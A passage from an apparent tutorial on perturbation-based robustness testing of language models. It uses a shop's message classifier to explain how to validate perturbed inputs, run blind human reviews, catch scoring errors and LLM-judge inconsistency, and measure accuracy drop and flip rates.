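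Libraries cover specialist notation least because edits can easily corrupt it. Brittlebench leaves equations unchanged, so its tests stay valid but don't measure how models handle different ways of writing an equation. Some general perturbations come close, such as NL-Augmenter's options to convert units and write numbers as words, and the changes to a number's precision in LLMorph's catalogue. Someone who knows the field still has to decide which forms are equivalent. For example, "0.5 g" and "500 mg" are the same dose, but "5.0 g" and "5 g" may imply different precision in a laboratory report.

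### Choosing entries and deciding what to write

A team can usually decide what it needs in an afternoon:

1. Read about 200 real inputs and list the variations that occur, with the expected effect of each on the answer.
2. Search the catalogues by what an entry edits, because its name may differ from the team's own term.
3. Run each candidate on 50 inputs, count how many it changes and read the results.
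4. Keep an entry that works as it is. If it sometimes changes the task, add protected words or a constraint. If it makes the wrong kind of edit, write a new transformation.
5. Record the library, version, name, parameters, seed and licence of everything the test uses.

The count in the third step can explain a suspiciously good result. Dhole and colleagues report that one transformation had no effect on a model's score for the movie-review sentences, but it had changed only 1% of them. In another result from the same data, the score fell 94 points with a change rate of zero. Unchanged text can't cause such a fall, so something probably went wrong in that run.

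For the shop, the decisions might look like this:

| What customers do | Closest existing entry | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out apostrophes | `apostrophe_drop` in perturber | Use it unchanged |
| Make typos on a phone | `realistic_typos` in perturber | Run it alongside `phone_typos`, so others can compare results |
| Dictate messages | Swaps of similar-sounding words in NL-Augmenter | Collect errors from real speech software |
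| Write "GB 48213" or "GB48213" | `number_format` in perturber | Write a new transformation |
| Split a request across messages | None | Write one that takes a whole conversation |

The new transformation for order numbers needs only a few lines of code, because it adds or removes the space between the letters and the digits. The team should first ask whoever runs the order system whether both forms always refer to the same order. If the two forms can refer to different orders, a different answer from the model could be correct.

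## Checking that the changed input still has the same answer

A changed answer counts against the model only if the old answer is still correct for the new text. The shop's team prevents some bad edits automatically, for example by protecting numbers and negations. Others get through, especially in paraphrases, so someone has to read the perturbed messages and needs a clear rule for rejecting them.

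### Meaning, correct answer and missing information

A perturbed input is valid for an invariance test if the correct answer stays the same and the text still contains enough information for a reader to work it out. People often say that a perturbation must also keep the meaning of the text, but an invariance test doesn't depend on that. The table applies all three conditions to edited versions of "where is my parcel, it was due tuesday", whose correct class is delivery.

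| Perturbed message | Same meaning | Same correct class | Enough information |
|---|---|---|---|
| where is my parcek, it was due tuesday | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| where is my parcel, it was due thursday | No | Yes | Yes |
| where is my refund, it was due tuesday | No | No | Yes |
| it was due tuesday | Partly | Yes | No |

The Thursday version has a different meaning, so it would be invalid for a model that checks how late a parcel is, but it is valid for one that only sorts messages. The last version could come from dictation software that missed the first half of the sentence. The customer still wants the parcel, so the right class is still delivery, but a reader can't tell whether "it" means a parcel or a refund.

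A test by Cho and colleagues lost information in a similar way when it changed "What is the capital of Chile?" to "What is the apitpul of Chile?" The person asking still wants the answer "Santiago", but a model that can't give it has not shown a weakness with ordinary spelling mistakes.

Meaning can also stay the same while the correct answer changes. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with its old synonym "wherefore" keeps the meaning but can change the correct class. Cho and colleagues point out that changing "great" to "superb" in a film review may raise the correct sentiment score.

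Preserving the meaning is a useful rule of thumb because it usually preserves the answer too. Similar wording is a much weaker guide. In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) contrast text with images, where a picture of a panda still shows a panda after a few pixels are altered. Changing "good" to "tolerable" leaves a review almost identical but can reverse its sentiment. They argue that only people can decide whether the correct answer is unchanged.

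In a test that expects a different answer, the edit may change too little. Suppose a program should replace a word with its opposite but picks a synonym instead. The model is then right to repeat its answer, and the test wrongly reports a failure.

### What happened when researchers checked old attacks

Many early attacks on language models replaced words with supposed synonyms, and their developers claimed that this kept the meaning. Morris and colleagues checked two of them, TextFooler and a genetic attack. For each attack and dataset, they took 100 successful examples and asked ten people per example whether the changes preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). They proposed requiring an average of at least 4. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. In one film review, TextFooler changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic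 ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

Morris and colleagues then gave TextFooler stricter constraints. The original attack accepted a replacement word if its embedding had a similarity of at least 0.5 to the old word's embedding. They asked people to rate pairs of words and pairs of passages, and used the ratings to choose new thresholds of 0.9 for words and 0.98 for whole passages. They also added a grammar checker. The average meaning rating rose to between 3.94 and 4.18 on three datasets, roughly the level they wanted. The attack's success rate against BERT fell from over 80% to under 20% on all five datasets they tried. The word threshold had the largest effect. Without it, the success rate went back up to between 53% and 87%.

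This fall shows how strongly a failure rate can depend on the validity rule, so a team should always report the two together. It doesn't show that most of the original successes were invalid, because strict limits also reject good synonyms, and the raters judged the meaning of each review, not whether it was still positive or negative. The models are also old, and both attacks searched for failures instead of sampling ordinary edits.

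It also left open whether people could find more valid attacks than a program. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), 43 crowd workers each edited four film reviews, replacing single words and seeing after each change how it affected a sentiment classifier. They made the classifier fail on 86% of the reviews when they could use any words, but succeeded on 49% of 170 reviews when they also had to keep the meaning and grammar.

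A separate group then rated the sentiment of the edited reviews. Only 58% of the workers' successful attacks still had the original sentiment, compared with 93% of TextFooler's. The workers therefore fooled the classifier while keeping the sentiment in about 28% of the reviews (0.49 × 0.58). They were poor judges of their own edits, perhaps because they could see which changes fooled the classifier, which may have tempted them to accept edits that changed the sentiment. The shop should therefore not rely on the people who write its paraphrases to check them.

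TextFooler's results also show that an edit can change a text's meaning without changing its correct answer. On IMDb film reviews, its edits scored only 3.41 out of 5 for preserving meaning in a study by Morris and colleagues, yet 93% kept the sentiment in a study by Mozes and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the two studies attacked different models. The sentiment probably survives because a long review contains many clues to it, so several bad synonyms can spoil the details without reversing the overall judgment.

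When the workers' edits failed to fool the classifier, 90% of the reviews kept their sentiment, compared with 58% when the edits succeeded. Two of the automatic attacks showed the same pattern (98% compared with 86%, and 97% compared with 82%). A good classifier should change its answer when an edit really reverses a review's sentiment, so invalid inputs are more common among apparent failures than among all perturbed inputs.

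### Three recent checks with different results

Three newer projects checked the output of their own perturbations and got rates that seem to contradict each other.

| Check | Items | Question | Who or what decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | 967 reported failures | Is this a real fault? | Three researchers, who divided the items | 62% real faults |
| Romanou and colleagues | 2,400 perturbed questions | Is the answer the same, with the needed information intact? | GPT-5 | 99.8% valid |
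| Tran | 313 pairs from six texts | Do both texts mean the same? | Llama 3.3 70B | Average of 67% for perturbations in scope |

Cho and colleagues picked three failures at random for each combination of model, task and metamorphic relation. They give the total as 967 in their results but 937 in their introduction, and Terragni also uses 937. The 62% figure gives rare and common failures the same weight, so it is an average across kinds of test rather than the share of real faults among all the failures. The 38% false alarm rate is within the 0% to 57% range that Cho and colleagues collected from 15 earlier studies of language software.

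Faulty input changes were the most common cause of the false alarms. Most of the others came from errors in comparing the outputs, such as treating two ways of saying "unknown" as different answers. Cho and colleagues also ran the failed tests ten times. Of the false alarms caused by faulty inputs, 46% recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real faults. An invalid input stays invalid no matter how often the model runs, so a team can't find these false alarms by repeating the test.

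Romanou and colleagues checked the four kinds of edit in Brittlebench that they considered most likely to change an answer: typos, deleted common words, merged words and split words. Three experts labelled 840 pairs, 35 for each edit on each of six benchmarks. GPT-5 then judged 2,400 examples, 100 for each edit on each benchmark, and rejected five. Typical problems were a split in "greater than" and a deleted "of" or "to" that left the relation between two quantities unclear.

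The 99.8% comes from GPT-5's labels, and the experts were probably stricter. GPT-5 agreed with them on 94% of the labels, and since it rejected almost nothing, most of the other 6% must be questions that it accepted and the experts rejected. Both also had the original question next to the perturbed one, which makes missing information easy to overlook, because anyone who has just read "capital" can guess what "apitpul" means. Brittlebench's default settings select about half of all words for typos, so a rate this close to 100% is somewhat suspicious.

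Tran used Llama 3.3 70B as the judge for *perturber*. Changes to formatting, padding and surface conventions such as quotation marks all scored 100%, and changes to words scored 74%. Adding an emotional phrase scored low because the judge treated it as part of the message, even though the phrase doesn't change the correct answer. As a control, Tran included perturbations that deliberately change the task, and the judge accepted 15% of them on average. The check also exposed two bugs in *perturber*, which Tran fixed. There were only six source texts, so one unusual text could noticeably change the results, and the score for JSON schemas depends on only one or two texts.

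The three rates differ partly because the projects measured different things. Tran's judge compared meanings, while Romanou and colleagues checked whether the original answer was still correct. Cho and colleagues looked for real faults, so their false alarms include scoring errors on valid inputs.

The studies also used different perturbations. Romanou and colleagues checked small edits to multiple-choice questions, where the answer options can help a reader recover a damaged word. Cho and colleagues tested 36 relations, including paraphrases and antonyms. They used a language model, Hermes 2, for the more complex edits and ran only preliminary checks on its output.

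The choice of items may matter even more, because Cho and colleagues reviewed only failures. Suppose 20 of 1,000 perturbed messages are invalid. The shop's model changes its answer on 80% of the invalid messages, often correctly, and on 5% of the valid ones. That makes 16 changed answers on invalid messages and 49 on valid ones, so about a quarter of the apparent failures (16 out of 65) are false alarms, even though 98% of the inputs are valid. A team that knows only the validity rate for all its inputs can't work out how many of its failures are real.

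### Embedding similarity

Many tools check meaning by comparing embeddings of whole texts, which come from a program called an encoder. The tool treats the two embeddings as vectors u and v and calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The result is 1 when both vectors point in the same direction, and lower the more they differ. A constraint then rejects every perturbed input that scores below some threshold. This check takes little enough computation to run on millions of texts, and it catches many rewrites that have changed the subject.

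The threshold means little until someone has compared it with human judgements. Morris and colleagues needed a similarity of 0.98 for whole passages, but that number applies to their encoder and kind of edit. Romanou and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.962 between original and perturbed questions, but they used a different encoder, so we can't tell from the two numbers whether their questions would meet Morris and colleagues' threshold. Switching to the straight-line distance between the vectors doesn't help. If both vectors have length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos(u, v), so the two measures rank pairs in the same order.

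A similarity score for the whole text can also miss small edits that change the meaning. If a rewrite of a customer's 100-word complaint drops one "not", the other 99 words are unchanged and the score may stay very high. A good paraphrase in different words may score lower, and then no threshold can accept the paraphrase while rejecting the rewrite that dropped "not".

The encoder can also score damaged text too highly. Xu and colleagues found that an attack called DeepFool sometimes got good similarity scores even though it often produced incoherent sentences. They had planned to measure fluency with a BERT model trained to recognise acceptable sentences, but dropped the model after it rated jumbled words as very acceptable.

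### LLM judges

An LLM judge can take the task into account as well as the wording. The shop could give it the three classes and ask whether the correct class has changed, which an embedding can't show. That makes the judge the better filter for paraphrases, but it has weaknesses too.

The judge can accept obvious changes in meaning. In one of Tran's examples, the original question is "What is the capital of France" and the rewrite begins "Why did the capital of France". The judge marked the two as having the same meaning. Tran prints only the beginning of the rewrite, but a question that starts with "Why did" is unlikely to have the answer "Paris".

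A judge may also overlook the same errors as the model that wrote the text. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o both to write paraphrases and to rate them. Its ratings matched the rounded average of three human ratings 83% of the time. But about 98% of the human ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5, so there were few bad paraphrases to test the judge on. Using a judge from another company at least reduces the risk that both models make the same mistake.

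A judge can also get a high score by accepting nearly everything, particularly when the edits are tiny, so Tran reports the edit distance next to the judge's verdict. A verdict of "same meaning" is weak evidence if the text has hardly changed, and stronger if half of the characters are different. Tran also considered embedding similarity, but it correlated with the judge's verdicts (0.57), so it added little. Edit distance was more independent (−0.37), but it doesn't measure meaning, so it can't correct a judge that is wrong.

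The shop can sensibly use both tools to discard bad paraphrases before the test, but people should make the final decision about the messages that affect the result.

### A blind review of the shop's messages

Suppose the team runs its paraphrase test on all 500 messages. The model's answer goes from right to wrong on 40 of them and from wrong to right on 18. Before the team reports these numbers, two members of the customer service staff who didn't write the paraphrases review a sheet of 200 messages:

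| Messages on the sheet | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases with a flip | 58 | Find the invalid flips |
| Random paraphrases without a flip | 102 | Estimate how many of the rest are invalid |
| Deliberately bad paraphrases | 20 | Test the reviewers |
| Unedited customer messages | 20 | Find errors in the original labels |

The reviewers work separately, choosing refund, delivery, other or "can't tell" for each message. They don't see the original message, its label or the model's answers, and they don't know which messages are flips. A paraphrase is valid if the reviewer's choice matches the label. This tests both conditions directly, because a reviewer who sees only the paraphrase can't fill in missing information from the original.

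The function below makes the sheet. Each message needs a random code, since a code such as "bad-07" would give the controls away.

```python
import csv, random

def review_sheet(items, bad, unedited, path, n_same=102, seed=0):
    rng = random.Random(seed)
    flips = [m for m in items if m["right_before"] != m["right_after"]]
    others = [m for m in items if m["right_before"] == m["right_after"]]
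    rows = flips + rng.sample(others, n_same) + bad + unedited
    rng.shuffle(rows)
    with open(path, "w", newline="", encoding="utf-8") as file:
        sheet = csv.writer(file)
        sheet.writerow(["code", "message", "class"])   # reviewers fill in the class
        for m in rows:
            sheet.writerow([m["code"], m["text"], ""])
```

The bad paraphrases should contain the mistakes the team fears most, such as a missing "if", a lost negation or a request with no object. Romanou and colleagues included deliberately poor paraphrases as about 5% of the items in their human ratings, to check that the raters used the whole scale. Morris and colleagues recommend adding easy items with known answers and discarding the work of people who get them wrong. If a reviewer misses five of the 20 bad paraphrases, the team should explain the task again and repeat the review. The team should also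 test the LLM judge on the same 20.

If both reviewers disagree with the label on two of the 20 unedited messages, some of the original labels are probably wrong, and a mismatch on a paraphrase may also come from a wrong label rather than from the paraphrasing. To find out, the team can show the reviewers the original and the paraphrase together and ask what changed.

Reviewers need a different question when a task has no fixed classes. Morris and colleagues advise asking whether the changes preserve the meaning, rather than how similar the two texts are. People tend to call two texts similar when they share most of their words, even if one changed word reverses the meaning. If a team has no labels, reviewers should answer the source and the perturbed input on separate days so that the team can compare the answers.

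### Measuring agreement

Two reviewers can agree on most items simply because almost all of them are valid. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the share of items on which they agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The team calculates it for the 160 actual test messages, not the controls, because obviously bad items would raise it.

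Suppose each reviewer rejects 10 of the 160 paraphrases, with eight rejected by both. They agree on 156, so pₒ is 0.975. Each accepts 93.75% of the paraphrases, so chance agreement is 0.9375² + 0.0625² ≈ 0.883. Kappa is (0.975 − 0.883) / (1 − 0.883), or about 0.79, which is good but less impressive than the raw agreement of 97.5%.

The difference between raw agreement and kappa is greater for an LLM judge. A judge that accepted every paraphrase without reading it would agree with either reviewer on 150 of the 160 messages, or 94%, but its kappa would be exactly 0. GPT-5 also reached 94% raw agreement with the experts on Brittlebench's small edits, but Romanou and colleagues give no kappa for that comparison. Among the experts, they report a raw agreement of 89% and a kappa of 0.71.

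### Removing invalid flips in both directions

A third person settles the four disagreements and confirms two of the rejections, so ten paraphrases are invalid in total. Eight of them are flips:

| Direction | Flips | Invalid | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to wrong | 40 | 6 | 34 |
| Wrong to right | 18 | 2 | 16 |

One of the six was a paraphrase of the message about the parcel needed by Friday that left out the condition: "parcel still hasn't come, i want my money back". The model correctly changed its answer to "refund", but the test counted this as an error because the label was still "delivery".

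An invalid paraphrase can also make the model look better. Suppose a customer asks "where is my refund? parcel went back last week" and the model wrongly answers "delivery". When the message is paraphrased as "my parcel went back last week, any news?", the model answers "refund". This matches the label, but both reviewers chose "can't tell" for the paraphrase, so the model was probably lucky.

Before the review, the paraphrases caused a net loss of 22 correct answers (40 right-to-wrong flips − 18 wrong-to-right flips). Removing invalid flips in both directions reduces the net loss to 18 (34 − 16). Teams are often tempted to review only the failures, because they would like to explain them away. Here, that would have given a net loss of 16 (34 − 18) and made the model look more robust than it is.

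The other two invalid paraphrases were among the 102 that didn't cause a flip. At that rate, the 340 that nobody reviewed probably include about seven more. Those matter little here, but a much higher rate would mean that the paraphrases as a whole are unreliable. The invalid share was 14% among the flips and 2% among the rest, which is why the sheet includes every flip but only a sample of the others.

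The team should leave invalid items out of the test altogether, as it does with messages that the typo function can't change. If several share a cause, such as a missing "if", the team should also correct the generator's prompt or add a constraint. It then has to generate new paraphrases for all 500 messages and rerun the whole test. If it replaced only the paraphrases that the model failed on, the model would get a second chance on those messages, and the failure rate would fall even if the new paraphrases were no better.

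## Scoring errors that look like model failures

After the blind review, the shop's paraphrase test still has 34 flips from right to wrong and 16 from wrong to right. The reviewers accepted all 50 paraphrases, so the correct classes haven't changed. The team also needs to check that the model really changed its answers, because the script that compared its replies with the labels could have misread some of them.

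### When a pattern match misreads the answer

The shop's model starts every reply with a class name, but it sometimes adds a reason. The software that sorts customers' messages reads only the first word. The team's test script searches the whole reply:

```python
def find_class(reply):
    for name in ("refund", "delivery", "other"):
        if name in reply.lower():
            return name
```

Suppose a customer asks "has my mug shipped yet? don't want a refund just want to know", and the model replies "delivery". To a paraphrase of the message, it replies "Delivery. The customer isn't asking for a refund." The model gave the same correct answer twice, but `find_class` looks for "refund" first, finds it in the second reply and reports a failure. A safer version reads only the start of the reply:

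```python
import re

def read_class(reply):
    start = re.match(r"\W*(refund|delivery|other)\b", reply.lower())
    return start.group(1) if start else None      # None: a person reads it
```

Free-text answers are harder to score because the same answer can use different words. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, give an example from NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories. The usual score is word-level F1, which combines the share of the model's words that match the correct answer (precision) with the share of the correct answer's words that the model used (recall). If the correct answer is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", precision and recall are both 1/2:

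F1 = 2 × (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2) = 0.5

If a perturbation leads the model to write "Fifty years" instead of "50 years", its score on that question halves. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes another problem with numbers, in a scorer for multilingual maths problems that treats every full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it. This scorer would read the German "1.000", which means one thousand, as 1.

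A scorer can fail to find the answer, or find it but not recognise it as correct. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard et al., 2026) measured both problems in 36 open models told to end each reply with "Final answer:" and the answer. On maths problems, pattern matching underestimated Llama-3 70B's accuracy by 30.4 points, 29.0 of them from replies in which the scorer found no answer. On questions about a passage, Gemma-3 27B nearly always followed the format but still lost 28.7 points because its answers were too wordy to match. Both gaps were measured against another language model's labels, which agreed with 97.5% of 3,212 human judgements.

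These errors affect some models more than others, so they can also distort comparisons between models. In *ABCD* (2026), the main extraction rule worked on over 95% of replies from most models but only about 70–80% of replies from two DeepSeek models, where it often failed because a space was missing. If a model gave no answer, the scorer picked one at random, which can produce a flip by itself in a perturbation test.

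### Comparing the probabilities of fixed answers

Many multiple-choice benchmarks don't ask the model to write anything. The scorer takes a question q and fixed answer strings a₁, …, aₘ, calculates how probable the model considers each string as the next piece of text, and picks the most probable:

ŷ = argmaxᵢ log P(aᵢ | q)

This is fast and needs no pattern matching, but it assumes the model would start its reply with one of those strings. Suppose the strings are the letters A to D, and B is correct. One prompt ends with "Answer:", and another asks the model to reply with "Option" and a letter. The probabilities below are invented.

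| Next token | Prompt ending in "Answer:" | Prompt asking for "Option" and a letter |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0.0002 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.0003 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.0006 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| Option | 0.005 | 0.98 |

With the second prompt, the model is about to write "Option B", as instructed. The scorer ignores "Option" and compares the probabilities of the four answer letters, which are tiny and have little to do with the model's choice. C has the highest, so the scorer records a wrong answer.

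### How much prompt sensitivity comes from the scorer

Hua and colleagues tested whether errors like these explain why models seem so sensitive to prompt wording. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each. Four models were open, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and three were commercial (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). They scored the replies with an LLM judge and also with each benchmark's usual automatic method, if it had one. They gave the judge, also Gemini 2.0 Flash, the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and asked whether the reply matched the correct answer.

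The usual way to score ARC-Challenge's science questions is to compare probabilities. With this method, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. Random guessing among four options also gives an accuracy of 0.25, so the lowest score is what we'd expect if the scorer were comparing meaningless probabilities.

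Hua and colleagues also checked whether the templates changed the ranking of the models. For each pair of templates, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation, where K is the number of models and dₖ is the difference between model k's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6(d₁² + … + d_K²) / (K(K² − 1))

A value of 1 means the models rank in the same order under both templates, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated. The table shows the average over all pairs of templates.

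| Benchmark | Models compared | Usual scorer | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | 7 | None available | 0.81 |

The judge made the rankings more stable on four of the five benchmarks that allow a comparison. They were still far from stable on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, where the correlation between rankings averaged 0.50. With four models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking only lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so the order often changed by more than that.

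A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave almost the same results on ARC-Challenge, except on Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers. The accuracy of those answers had a standard deviation of 0.020 when Gemini 2.0 Flash judged them itself and 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini did, so some of the variation came from the judge.

### How far the result reaches

Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity is an artifact of scoring. They make a strong case for the templates they tested, but many of those templates changed the requested answer format. One asked for "I have chosen option" followed by the choice, another ended with "Response:", and some numbered the options instead of lettering them. These changes are the most likely to break a rigid scorer. Typos in a question don't change the answer format, so scoring errors probably explain less of the accuracy that models lose to typos in benchmarks like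 Brittlebench.

The MATH result suggests that a team doesn't always need an LLM judge. The rule-based scorer there simplifies expressions and checks whether they are mathematically equal, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's. But a stable scorer can still be inaccurate, for example if it rejects the same share of correct answers under every template. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also used a scorer that checks mathematical equality, and its verdicts on MATH were correct only 73.3% of the time. They gave the models no worked examples. Hua and colleagues did provide examples, and these may have helped the models mark their final answers correctly.

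The human check is the best evidence that some of the sensitivity is real. For each benchmark, three students marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same under every template for only 73% of the questions, ranging from 52% on GPQA Diamond to 88% on SimpleQA. The remaining 27% is higher than the share that would flip between any two templates, because one different verdict out of 12 is enough for a question to count.

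Hua and colleagues read the 73% as a sign that templates hardly matter, which is fair for average accuracy. But on ARC-Challenge, the verdict changed on seven of the 50 questions for Gemma-2, while its overall accuracy barely moved because gains and losses largely cancelled out. The same can happen in a paraphrase test. A team that cares about individual customers should count changed verdicts as well as compare averages.

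### Rewording the answer options

Comparing probabilities can also go wrong when the prompt stays the same, because the result depends on how the benchmark's author worded each option. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) proposes ParaEval to reduce this effect. A language model writes five paraphrases of every option, and the scorer gives each option the score of its most probable wording.

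Suppose a question asks how to find the colour of a mineral's powder. The wrong option and the log-probabilities below are invented. A log-probability closer to zero means a more probable answer.

| Option | Original wording | Most probable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile": −21 | "Streak test": −6 |
| Wrong | "Shine a bright light on the mineral": −15 | "Light test": −9 |

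The scorer picks the wrong option when the options have their original wording, but the correct one when each has its most probable wording. Janeiro and colleagues found that models prefer "Streak test" to the longer description.

The ParaEval paper tested its method on English and Spanish models trained on the same documents, translated for the Spanish models, so that both would learn the same facts. With ordinary scoring, the smallest English model beat its Spanish counterpart by 2.7 points on MMLU. ParaEval reduced the gap to 0.5 points. The paper also tested a model trained on English text that had been translated into Spanish and back. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best continuation of a text, this model scored 4.4 points below the ordinary English model with ordinary scoring, but 1.3 points above it with ParaEval. Translation may lose some facts, so the models' knowledge was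 probably not identical, but the second comparison shows that wording affects scores within one language too.

Janeiro and colleagues also report that accuracy rises by several points if they paraphrase only the correct answer. That is weaker evidence, because choosing the best of several wordings can only help the correct option. Paraphrasing every option is fairer, and it didn't raise accuracy in every case. For the smallest English model on ARC-Easy, it changed 102 answers from wrong to right and 149 from right to wrong, roughly a tenth of all answers, although the questions and the model stayed the same.

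A team that scores by probability can use ParaEval to test typos in the question, as long as it uses the same paraphrased options before and after adding the typos. If a flip disappears with the paraphrased options, their original wording probably contributed to it. The shop can't use ParaEval because its model returns no probabilities. For free-text answers, any team can do as Janeiro and colleagues do and add other correct phrasings to the list of accepted answers.

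### Judges are sensitive to wording too

An LLM judge can recognise "Fifty years" as "50 years", but its verdict may depend on how the tester words its instructions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested five judge models with an original prompt and four rewordings for each task. Agreement was measured with Fleiss' kappa, which handles more than two raters. Kappa was 0.89 when the same prompt was repeated five times. Across the five wordings, it averaged 0.40 in the paper's main table, though the text gives 0.24. People who received the reworded instructions reached 0.80.

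Most of this evidence is about kinds of judgement that a perturbation test doesn't need. The judges that checked answers for correctness scored them from 1 to 5 instead of marking them right or wrong. Their average kappa was 0.47, although GPT-oss-120B reached 0.85. On a reading test, rewording the prompt still changed which of four models came first in three of four comparisons. On yes-or-no questions about dialogue, such as whether a reply was understandable, the original prompt agreed with the consensus of the five wordings 94.7% of the time.

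*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) separates the effect of rewording a judge's instructions from the judge's own randomness. The study measured how often each of 25 judges agreed with itself across two runs with the same instructions, and how often it did so across two wordings. When judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, agreement was on average 18.1 percentage points lower across wordings than across identical runs. When they answered yes or no to whether a statement was true, the difference was 5.7 points.

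In a test with 500 questions, 5.7 points is about 28 verdicts, so a team that reworded its judge's prompt between the runs on the source and perturbed inputs could create dozens of false flips. The number may be smaller when the judge can compare each reply with a known answer, which is easier than judging without one, as these judges did. In a smaller test, *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) found that 92.0% of 299 verdicts stayed the same when the judge's prompt changed.

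Judges can also accept wrong answers, which hides real failures. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025), a judge accepted more than half of the answers that exact matching had rejected, for every type of answer except dates. Many of those answers were probably correct, but the judge was more lenient than people when the answer was someone's job.

### A scoring check for the shop

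The team saved the model's full replies, so it can check the scoring without running the model again. It first reads both replies for each of the 50 flips, since the script may have misread either one. Eight flips turn out to be scoring errors:

| Direction | Valid flips | Scoring errors | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to wrong | 34 | 5 | 29 |
| Wrong to right | 16 | 3 | 13 |

In the five cases, the model chose the correct class both times, but its second reply also mentioned another class. In the three cases, it was wrong both times. One of those customers wanted a refund, and the model replied "delivery" to the original and "Delivery. No refund requested." to the paraphrase. The script found "refund" in the second reply and marked it correct. Correcting all eight scores reduces the net loss from 18 correct answers to 16.

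If the team read only the flips, it would miss scoring errors that hide a flip. It therefore runs `read_class` on all 980 replies, two for each of the 490 messages left after the blind review, and compares the results with those of `find_class`. The results differ for eight replies, all from flips the team has already corrected. For free-text answers, the second method could be an LLM judge, and a person should read the replies where the two methods give different results.

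The scorer must stay the same for both runs. An LLM judge needs the same model version, settings and prompt each time, and the prompt should preferably ask only whether the answer is right or wrong. It should also include the original question in both runs. Otherwise, typos in the perturbed input may affect the judge's verdict as well as the model's answer. The original question is enough to judge either reply because the perturbed input, if valid, has the same correct answer.

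The team should also check that the transformation didn't alter the answer format. A typo function applied to the whole prompt could turn "refund, delivery or other" into "refund, delivert or other", and the model might copy the misspelled name. If the number of replies in which `read_class` finds no class rises sharply, say from two before the perturbation to 20 after it, the team should check the instructions before concluding that the model failed.

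Some formatting errors affect customers. The shop can disregard these eight flips because its live software reads only the first word of each reply. If that software searched the whole reply, as the test script did, the mug customer's message would go to the refund queue even though the model had classified it correctly. The team would then need to fix the software and report the error separately from the model's mistakes.

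## Measuring the effect and separating it from chance

The shop's paraphrase test now has 490 valid messages with corrected scores. Suppose the model classified 441 of the originals correctly (90%). On the paraphrases, it made 29 new errors and corrected 13 old ones, so it classified 425 correctly (86.7%). The model doesn't always give the same answer twice, and another 490 messages would have produced different numbers. The team therefore has to work out both how large the effect is and how much of it could be chance.

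### Ways to measure the effect

Let N be the number of items, b the flips from right to wrong and c the flips from wrong to right. The two simplest measures are:

accuracy drop = (b − c) / N = (29 − 13) / 490 ≈ 3.3 points

flip rate = (b + c) / N = (29 + 13) / 490 ≈ 8.6%

The shop can use the accuracy drop to work out how many more messages will go to the wrong queue, and the flip rate to see how often the outcome changes between the two wordings.

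A team without labels can instead use the failure rate from Cho and colleagues, the number of broken metamorphic relations divided by the number of tests. It can be higher than the flip rate because it also counts changes between two wrong classes. Zhang and colleagues use "flip rate" differently, to mean how often the most influential word changes.

With more than one variant of each item, there are more measures to choose from. In this invented example, 1 means a correct answer and 0 a wrong one:

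| Message | Original | Typos | Paraphrase | No apostrophes | Share correct (pᵢ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 50% | 75% | 75% | |

The worst variant is typos, with an accuracy of 50%. The worst case for each message is stricter, because a message counts as correct only if the model gets every variant right:

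worst-case accuracy = (number of items with pᵢ = 1) / N = 1/4 = 25%

Like the failure rate over several random typos, this figure depends on the number of variants. Within-item variance measures how much the results for the same message vary:

within-item variance = (p₁(1 − p₁) + … + p_N(1 − p_N)) / N ≈ 0.14

It is 0 if the model gets each message either right in all variants or wrong in all variants, and it reaches its maximum of 0.25 if the model gets every message right in exactly half of the variants.

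### Many flips, little change in accuracy

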